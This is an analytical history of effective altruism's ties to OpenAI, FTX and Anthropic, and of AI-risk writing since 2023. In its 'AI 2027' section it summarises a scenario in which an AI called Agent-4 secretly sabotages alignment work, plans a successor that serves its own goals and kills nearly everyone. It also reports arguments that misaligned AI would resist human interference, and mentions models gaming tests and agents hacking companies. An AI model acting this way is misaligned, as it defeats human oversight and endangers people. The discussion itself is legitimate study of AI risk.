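Critics almost immediately blamed the movement for the crisis at OpenAI. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company, wrote in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that the directors had misapplied their "religion of 'effective altruism'". Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI* described Microsoft and Altman as outmanoeuvring the effective altruists on the board.

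McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, as the EA Forum post *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* pointed out at the time. Toner's ties to effective altruism were her past job at Open Philanthropy and its funding of CSET. An OpenAI spokesman, quoted in The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, nevertheless said that none of the directors was an effective altruist. He may have been describing what the directors called themselves, while the critics were looking at links through jobs and funding.

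These ties can't explain the vote on their own. If Toner and McCauley had planned the dismissal out of ideology, they would have needed a lot of help from people outside the movement. They had only two of the six votes, and even the three directors Semafor counted as having deep ties to the movement could not have removed Altman by themselves. Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, also voted to dismiss him and probably asked for Sutskever's memo. Sutskever had wanted a change for a year, and he testified that he had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023.

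A remark Toner made after the dismissal is the evidence most favourable to the critics. Executives warned the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. According to The Decoder, she explained that she was responding to "intimidation tactics" by a company lawyer. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could easily reach her view, but so could someone who had only read OpenAI's charter, which says the company's main duty is to humanity.

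Sutskever also described a proposal, on the weekend after the dismissal, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner replied that she had not arranged the call and that he was wrong about the others' support, according to Marketing AI Institute. Practical obstacles ended the talks very quickly. Nobody has produced evidence that the directors removed Altman to bring in Anthropic, and they had already removed him before the talks. The suspicion is understandable, though, because a merger would have put people with long-standing ties to Karnofsky in charge of both companies.

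Toner may also have had a personal reason to distrust Altman. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Altman and Sutskever discussed asking her to leave the board. Sutskever supported the idea at least once. This was an ordinary boardroom quarrel, and it could have influenced her whatever her views on existential risk.

Semafor's complaint about inexperience has more evidence behind it. Semafor wrote that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms", a line that Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* quotes and questions. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. WilmerHale found that the directors acted without a full inquiry, gave important partners no notice and did not let Altman respond. Sutskever's memo had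 suggested people for the board to interview, but he knew of no discussion about doing so. He and D'Angelo took part in the same rushed decision, so effective altruists weren't the only ones who made these mistakes.

After Altman's return, the safety-minded directors lost their influence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for very capable AI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", according to The Mendocino Voice. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and the team researching how to align superintelligent systems, and she left. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI against Musk, and the judge dismissed his claims, KTVU reported. The verdict did not decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

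### Bankman-Fried's route to FTX

In 2013, MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and persuaded him to earn money in finance and give it away. After working at the trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried started the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in autumn 2017. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits and recruited mainly effective altruists. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million in the cryptocurrency Ether. These details come from TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, an investigation based on documents and interviews with seven people.

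The partnership lasted only months. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other managers asked Bankman-Fried to resign. They accused him in writing of negligence, misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain. An engineer told TIME that the firm didn't know how much money it had and kept no clear record of its trades. When Bankman-Fried refused to resign, the managers left, along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees. He rebuilt the firm in Hong Kong and in spring 2019 opened FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

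By August 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried was worth about $12.8 billion, and Vox estimated the resources behind effective altruism at $26.6 billion, so nearly half of the movement's expected money depended on one company's value. He had spent $10 million on a failed attempt to get an effective altruist elected to Congress. His foundation also offered to bring other effective altruists to the Bahamas, where FTX was based, and house them free for up to six months.

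FTX's main charity, the Future Fund, opened in February 2022 under Nick Beckstead. In less than nine months it gave over $160 million to effective altruist causes, TIME reports. The recipients connected to MacAskill were:

| Recipient | Grant | MacAskill's connection |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $17.9 million | Advisory board member |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $13.9 million | Co-founder |
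| Global Priorities Institute | $1.2 million | Chair of the advisory board |
| Total | $33.0 million | |

This is about a fifth of what the Future Fund gave away. MacAskill also advised the fund, so the overlap was a conflict of interest, though all three groups had other funders and did the kind of work the fund was set up to support.

### The collapse and the warnings

FTX secretly lent Alameda billions of dollars in customer deposits that it was supposed to keep safe. Alameda spent the money on trading, investments, political donations and charity. Much of what Alameda owned was FTT, a token that FTX had created, so the token's value depended on confidence in FTX. In early November 2022 a news site published details of Alameda's balance sheet, and a rival exchange said it would sell its FTT. The price fell, customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy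 on 11 November with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

MacAskill wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that, if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, "he betrayed me". But TIME found that at least three people had warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, and that Beckstead and Karnofsky had also heard warnings. Mac Aulay told them that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, was the sole owner of a company he had promised to share, and had relationships with subordinates. One person wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed their worries as "rumor". A former Alameda engineer said MacAskill "basically took Sam's side". MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky did not answer TIME's detailed questions. MacAskill and Beckstead said an independent investigation was under way.

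Nobody who gave a warning claims to have reported a crime or foreseen the fraud. A former Alameda employee writes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who left before FTX existed could not have known first-hand how it would treat its customers. Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019. The movement's leaders therefore had evidence about Bankman-Fried's character but not about stolen deposits.

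To illustrate how much that evidence should have changed their minds, suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of rich cryptocurrency founders commit a major fraud, and that former colleagues make accusations like these about half of the fraudsters and a tenth of the honest founders. Someone who hears the accusations should then raise the chance of fraud from 2% to about 9%. It would still be reasonable to think Bankman-Fried was probably honest, but a 9% chance of fraud is enough to justify asking for audited accounts before building new charities around his money, and it is certainly a reason not to recommend him to others. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked whether he vouched for him, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

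TIME's sources suspected that leaders ignored the warnings because they wanted the money. That motive fits 2018 less well, because Bankman-Fried was not yet a billionaire when MacAskill reportedly took his side. In 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism did look into its dealings with Alameda, according to a person the investigators contacted, and Bankman-Fried left the centre's board that year. The motive is more plausible for 2022, when Beckstead and MacAskill had strong reasons to reconsider what they had heard but would have risked far more by doing so than in 2018.

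Critics also blamed the movement's ideas. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value and a 49% chance of destroying it all. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by 22%, but the chance that anything is left by then is about one in 840.

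A donor who cares about other people has reason to take more financial risk than a selfish investor, because a second billion can help as many strangers as the first but hardly changes the owner's life. This reasoning fails when one donor supplies nearly half of a movement's money. If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt suggested, each doubling adds the same amount of good, but losing everything removes far more than a doubling adds. The reasoning also doesn't justify theft. MacAskill and Pummer's definition of effective altruism explicitly rules out stealing, and Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reports MacAskill's view that Bankman-Fried had not embodied the movement's morals.

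Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk helps explain how he could have gambled with other people's money, but thousands of people have earned to give without defrauding anyone. The movement contributed more directly by providing investors, recruits and public support, which helped him get started and look trustworthy.

### Investigations, settlements and lost money

The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Charities that had already received money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover payments made before it failed and share them among creditors. Some grantees had already spent the money on salaries.

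Effective Ventures, whose British and American charities housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed in a late 2023 settlement to return about $27 million, which it said was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Britain's Charity Commission opened a formal inquiry into its British arm. In 2024, Effective Ventures reported that a law firm it had hired to investigate found no evidence that anyone there knew about the fraud. The finding is useful, but TIME's sources had not alleged that anyone knew of a crime. Effective Ventures did not publish the full report, so outsiders still lack a detailed account of how each leader responded to the warnings of 2018 and 2019.

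The loss of money affected even people who had never dealt with FTX. Open Philanthropy invited Future Fund grantees left without funding to apply to it, but raised its standard for new grants aimed at the long-term future, because its staff had been spending on the assumption that FTX would provide billions more and its own donors' shares had fallen in value. A young researcher who might easily have won a grant in the summer of 2022 could be turned down six months later with the same proposal. The movement again depended mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna, and surveys found that members' morale had dropped.

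MacAskill and Beckstead left the boards of Effective Ventures, and the remaining trustees decided to split its projects into independent charities. Sharing a single legal entity had saved on administration, but one project's FTX grant could expose all of them to a claim. Separate boards limit that danger, but they don't ensure that anyone will investigate the next large donor, particularly if the same small group still recommends donors to one another.

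### Anthropic's founders, investors and trustees

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues, including Chris Olah, and founded Anthropic in 2021 to build advanced AI with more attention to safety. Dario Amodei and Olah already had ties to the effective altruism network, as Karnofsky had relied on their views about AI in 2016.

People from the network also provided much of Anthropic's early money. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in a second round of $580 million, for shares without voting rights. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay the customers whose money he had taken. Anthropic therefore received a lot of money that probably came from fraud, but nobody has shown that its leaders knew this.

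Moskovitz's investment creates a different problem because Open Philanthropy, which he funds, also paid for research groups that assess companies like Anthropic. Even if he sincerely wants both a successful company and strict critics, a researcher who depends on his grants might hesitate to publish a damaging finding about a company he has invested in, even if nobody asks her to withhold it.

In 2023 Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to limit investors' influence. The trust holds a special class of shares that pay nothing but let the trustees choose some of the company's directors, and over time a majority. The trustees own no stake in Anthropic. In principle, a board with a majority chosen by the trustees could put safety ahead of profit without fear that investors would replace it.

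All five of the first trustees had some link to the network:

| Trustee | Link to the network |
|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, then ran CSET |
| Paul Christiano | Founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Zach Robinson | Ran the American arm of Effective Ventures |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Had been a senior manager at GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | Ran Evidence Action, a charity with GiveWell's support |

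These links come from jobs and funding, and don't show that the trustees shared one view about AI. Bahl and Shah are best known for their work on global health. Matheny and Christiano left within about a year, and later trustees have included Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank in Washington.

Anthropic acknowledges that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, so the trust offers less protection than its power to appoint directors suggests. OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal lasted less than a week. They faced pressure from employees, who expected a share sale that might have collapsed without him and who could all be offered jobs at Microsoft. Anthropic's trustees might face the same pressure in a serious dispute, since employees with valuable shares could side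 with the investors.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on how it should prepare for the risks of more capable models. The move was consistent with his years of arguing that safety-minded people should have influence inside AI companies. Anthropic's president is his wife and its chief executive is his brother-in-law, so outsiders may reasonably want somebody else to check his judgement of whether the company is safe.

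### What Anthropic's leaders say about the label

Anthropic's leaders reject the label "effective altruist". Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also told interviewers he is not a member. Curi and Caputo (2026) collect these statements in an Axios report, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The report covers a memo circulating in the White House that names Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement.

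Anthropic's leaders say they are not effective altruists, but their denials are weak evidence about how much they once owed to the movement. Amodei's documented role was as a friend and technical adviser to one of its largest funders. Calling him a builder of the network exaggerates what he did, since other people founded GiveWell, Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

In deciding whether to trust Anthropic, the company's structure matters more than the effective altruist label. A chief executive could have too much power over the trustees or run a dangerous laboratory, however committed he is to effective altruism.

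### Did safety-minded founders speed up the race?

In September 2026 an Economist editorial, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, said that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the danger would control the technology. It argued that they "probably accelerated AI's progress" by creating more laboratories and therefore more competition. Many people inside the movement had already made this charge. Karnofsky has acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world, which would make the 2017 grant a mistake.

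Anthropic has argued that powerful AI is coming whatever it does, and that it is better to have companies focused on safety among the leaders than to leave the work to less careful ones. This argument depends on how much more careful the new company is, how likely it is to lead, and how much it hurries everybody else. Founding it reduces the overall risk only if:

rise in the chance that a careful company leads × (risk with a careless leader − risk with a careful leader) > extra risk from a faster race

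In the invented example below, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if the leader is careless. The new company raises the chance that the leader is careful from 10% to 40%.

| | Careful leader brings a 5% risk | Careful leader brings a 12% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk without the new company | 14% | 14.7% |
| Overall risk with it, ignoring speed | 11% | 13.8% |
| Extra risk from speed that would cancel the benefit | 3 points | 0.9 points |

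The company can do good even if it speeds up the race noticeably, provided its founders are much more careful than their rivals. If commercial pressure leaves them only slightly more careful, even a small acceleration would make it harmful.

There is good evidence that powerful AI would have come without OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google also had more money and computers than either OpenAI or Anthropic. But the "others" in Anthropic's argument have some ties to the network too. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, another early investor, through the Singularity Institute's conference. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by interesting people in it and by influencing the decision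 to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the history partly supports his claim. The argument that somebody else would have built powerful AI therefore defends Anthropic, which joined an existing race in 2021, better than it defends the whole network since 2000.

ChatGPT is the clearest case of acceleration. Its success in November 2022 pushed Google and other companies to release their own chatbots quickly. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by that summer but held it back, partly to avoid starting such a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had started one. Anthropic gave up an early lead by waiting, but it delayed the race by a few months at most. Toner and McCauley sat on the board that was supposed to oversee OpenAI, and by Toner's account they learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. This counts heavily against the hope behind the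 2017 grant that a board seat would bring influence when it mattered.

Safety research also helped make the product possible. In 2017 Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues showed how to train an AI using people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They saw this as a step towards machines that pursue what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Companies also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so it made AI both more commercially appealing and easier for people to control. Other researchers would probably have found something similar, though perhaps not as soon.

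The claim that less careful people would have taken their place is harder to test, because nobody can observe an industry without these companies. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. This suggests that a company at the frontier can change at least its rivals' published policies. But OpenAI, which was founded to make AI safe, dissolved two of its safety teams in 2024, the year after the directors' defeat. According to The Mendocino Voice, Campbell agreed under cross-examination that commercial AI products needed a lot of computing power, but said that the mission did not necessarily need it.

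The Economist also warned that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley believe only they can be trusted with the technology. Even if the founders are more careful than their rivals, a few people would still decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Cremer and Kemp made the same objection to Ord. Anthropic's trust only partly addresses this objection, because the trustees are also a small group whom the public did not choose.

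By September 2026 Amodei was publicly arguing for a slowdown, and Curi and Caputo report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had also called for one after AI agents hacked outside companies. Such a call can carry more weight from the head of a leading laboratory than from an outside critic, so the strategy of working inside the laboratories has had some benefit. But calling for a slowdown is easier than giving up something that competitors could take, as OpenAI did that month when it dropped plans to release its latest model, which had appeared too dangerous in tests.

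## Since 2023: writing for the general public

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people could try a capable AI themselves, so writers worried about AI no longer had to start by persuading readers that such machines were possible. Over the next three years, people in and around the network published open letters, a month-by-month story about losing control of AI, a best-selling book and videos with millions of views. As their audience grew, they wrote more about people alive today and less about the trillions who might live in the future.

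### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, take over jobs, including fulfilling ones, and eventually replace humanity. The signers included Stuart Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company earlier that month. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory paused its training.

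Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, objected that the signers worried about imaginary machines and ignored the harm companies were already doing to workers and the public. They blamed this on longtermism. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. He wrote in TIME that building a superhuman AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone on Earth. He argued that governments should ban such work indefinitely and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

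In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit run by Dan Hendrycks, organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included hundreds of professors and the heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis.

The signers of the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI could all agree to it because it didn't commit them to doing anything. Altman could sign it and go on building AI, so his signature shows that he thought extinction was possible, but not what he would give up to prevent it. The list of names also doesn't show how likely the signers thought extinction was, or what share of AI researchers agreed with them. Still, Karnofsky had criticized the Singularity Institute in 2012 because hardly any computer scientists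 endorsed its worries. After May 2023 that criticism no longer applied to the general worry, although few of the signers had endorsed Yudkowsky's version of it.

### 80,000 Hours concentrates on advanced AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but kept publishing advice about many others. On 20 March 2025 the charity announced on the EA Forum that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The main reason, according to Bowerman (2025) in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, was that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. Staff also thought that laws and norms about AI were still open to influence, and that they had too few writers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

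The shift towards AGI affected some of the charity's work more than the rest. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that the job board would keep listing jobs outside AI, with a higher bar, because listing them takes little time away from AI. An article on nuclear weapons takes as much effort as one on AI, so the charity expected to stop publishing new articles on subjects unrelated to AI for the foreseeable future. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so advising would change less than the podcast, which had covered a wide range of subjects.

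The staff called the decision a bet and acknowledged that it would leave other problems more neglected. They suggested that somebody else start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. Jess Binksmith, replying to critics on the charity's behalf, argued that an explicit focus would at least show readers more clearly what it thought mattered most, since they had previously seen a list of many causes.

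One Forum user, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to promise in advance to return to its old approach if, for example, AI models had failed to reach a named benchmark by 2030. The charity had said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing but would need fairly strong reasons to change course. Without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell what evidence would be enough. After January 2026 the charity changed "AGI by 2030" to "AGI within the next decade", because its staff now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they gave neither period a probability above 50%. The later date weakens the case for hurrying but doesn't undermine the case for choosing AI, since a career begun in 2025 would still have several years to make a difference.

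The charity also wanted to reach people who would never look for careers advice. In July 2025, its YouTube channel, AI in Context, released a documentary-style video about a scenario that five forecasters and writers had published that spring. The video drew millions of views. Unlike the podcast's subscribers, most of whom had come looking for long interviews, many of the video's viewers had probably never heard of effective altruism.

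### "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he risked losing most of his family's wealth. He then started the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes how superhuman AI might arrive, with dates, budgets and dialogue between the main players. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

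Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster because he had published a similar scenario in 2021, running to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of that scenario's misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to win at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted didn't come. Alexander still judged the 2021 forecast remarkably accurate, but he co-wrote the new one, so readers may want to check the 2021 post for themselves.

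The authors wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They threw that draft away and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and comments from over 100 people informed the result. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027 they needed a model of what happens when AI does AI research, and they used four milestones:

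| Milestone | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|
| AI matches the best programmers in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| AI does the same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 |
| AI is vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| AI is much better than the best person at every mental task | December 2027 |

They estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the work. If people needed five years and AI made research ten times faster, the step would take six months. The dates therefore depend heavily on the speed-up, and nobody has observed one that large. They thought progress from the first milestone to the last could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they described.

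In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the race, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. During training, OpenBrain rewards an AI called Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks, but can check whether it is honest only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 ends up pursuing research and influence for their own sake and secretly plans to build a successor that serves its goals. The researchers notice that when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. The evidence is alarming but not conclusive, and stopping would give up the lead over China.

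The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. In the other, a committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a model whose reasoning people can read in English. The new model speeds up research 20 times rather than 70, and people keep control, though only a very small group directs the AI. AI 2027 states that even this ending is not a recommendation.

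A detailed story is persuasive partly because readers can picture it, but each detail makes the whole less likely. Karnofsky raised this objection to the Singularity Institute's scenario in 2012. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the report, accepts this trade-off and argues that it is worth working through specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely. He and his co-authors also explain that 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts, while their medians were later. Some readers missed both points. Cityview (2025), a local paper in Iowa, told its readers that AI will soon outthink us, "then kill us, the report predicts".

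Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the race ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that *AI 2027* gives the attacker the technology of 2030 but leaves the defenders with roughly that of today, although the same progress would also improve people's defences. This is a good reason to doubt that biological weapons would be so decisive. It's less persuasive if people depend on AI to build those defences and all the most capable systems are working together against humanity, as they are in the story. Buterin's argument therefore requires that some advanced AI remains trustworthy, which is the question at issue.

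The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts instead that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The first prediction already looks doubtful, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company in 2026.

### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, but that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

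| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario's jump from automated programming to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, from about 21 to about 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become 32 and 49 months, and the jump runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median estimate for fully automated programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

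The forecasters graded their own predictions and chose an average that lowered their score. Counting all fifteen predictions equally would have given 75%, but seven concerned computing power, so they averaged by category. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published in 2025. The length of programming task AI can complete grew slightly faster than they had meant to forecast, but only two-thirds as fast as the graph showed.

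The 65% is good evidence of how well the authors can extend trends over nine months. It provides little evidence about the second half of the story, where an AI deceives its makers and governments have to react, because none of the graded predictions depended on those events.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky had by then given up hope of solving the problem within the field. On April Fools' Day 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", a joke he seemed mostly to mean (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Three years later, in line with MIRI's shift from research to advocacy, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book making their argument to the general public.

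In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that engineers grow modern AI rather than design it, by adjusting billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training. Engineers can't tell from the numbers what goals the system has, and goals that produce good behaviour in training may produce very different behaviour once the system has new options. Evolution, for example, shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and people later invented sweeteners with no energy in them. A superhuman machine with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to stop people from interfering and the ability to do so. Nobody would survive a failure, so engineers would not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to large-scale work on general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

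The first two steps have a good deal of support, since researchers struggle to read a model's goals and have caught models exploiting flaws in tests. The title's claim depends more on the last step. If AI improves gradually, engineers may learn from failures in systems too weak to kill everyone, as they do in other fields. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to one that can defeat its makers. Yudkowsky and Hanson had a similar disagreement in 2008. "Everyone dies" is a much more confident claim than either side's evidence can justify.

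The book reached The New York Times's best-seller lists, but the newspaper's reviewer, Stephen Marche, compared it to a Scientology manual. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) pointed out that Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right. That is fair, because a failed forecast is a reason to trust the forecaster's confidence less, but the arguments about AI have to be judged separately.

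Several of the disappointed reviewers shared the authors' concern about AI. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than Yudkowsky's earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises it doesn't fully explain. An EA Forum reviewer, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had hoped for a clear account of how current systems work and why safety research might fail, but didn't find one. Transformer's *Book Review* called it a potential wake-up call that was "such a chore to read".

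On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander connected the quarrel to a disagreement about tactics. He wrote that incrementalists think moderate language keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen, while MIRI's staff think the public is tired of cautious phrasing and would respond to a blunt warning. Both groups say what they believe, and each also thinks its own message is better publicity. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book reached eighth place among non-fiction on Apple Books, but sales can't show which group is right, because many of the early buyers were probably convinced already. A fairer test would be to send the book to a random half of a group of undecided readers and ask the whole group about AI some months later.

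### From future generations to people alive now

The same catastrophe looks quite different in the texts of 2003 and 2021 and in those of 2025:

| Text | Who loses |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, "Astronomical Waste" (2003) | 10²⁹ potential people for each second of delay in settling space |
| Greaves and MacAskill, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021) | Between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ people who might live in the future |
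| Center for AI Safety's statement (2023) | Humanity, as in a pandemic or nuclear war |
| "AI 2027" (2025) | The inhabitants of major cities in mid-2030, and then nearly everyone else |
| "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (2025) | Everyone |

The change is even more explicit in reviews. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the book's central claim as "we are all going to die horrible deaths" if AI companies succeed.

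Shorter timelines made this way of arguing possible. Many readers could expect to be old or dead by 2050, which was once Cotra's median for transformative AI, but most will still be alive if it arrives in the early 2030s. A 40-year-old American has roughly a 3% chance of dying in the next ten years. If she believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in that time, she would have reason to consider it a bigger danger to her than all other causes of death combined. She doesn't need any view about people who don't yet exist to reach this conclusion.

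The new argument doesn't justify the ten-million-year delays that Bostrom's did, because people alive now won't live that long. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. In the extreme case where safe AI would end all deaths at once, 60 million people would die during a one-year delay, so the delay would benefit existing people only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. A reader who cares only about people alive now may therefore favour a pause of several years, but has no reason to accept one of several centuries.

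Some writers inside the movement still use the older argument. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours described its goal as doing the most good for others "over the long term". The movement's public case now differs in emphasis from its internal reasons, although extinction would be terrible on either account.

### Forethought and life after superintelligence

MacAskill now works at Forethought, a small research group in Oxford that studies what else could go wrong, or right, if AI progress becomes very fast. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argued that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that institutions would not speed up to match. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, leaders would have had little more than a day to resolve it, instead of 13 days.

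Forethought's researchers worry about dangers that would remain even if engineers solved alignment, such as a coup. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but a leader with an army of obedient machines and AI officials would not need their consent. Tom Davidson, who built Open Philanthropy's updated model of AI timelines, now studies this problem at Forethought. Cotra and Carlsmith also left the funder in 2025. In his annual letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger writes that he is sad to lose them but glad that people can now do this work at groups such as Forethought and METR.

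MacAskill's "Better Futures" essays move the discussion back to the long run. He treats the value of the future as the product of two quantities:

value of the future = chance of survival × how good the future is if we survive

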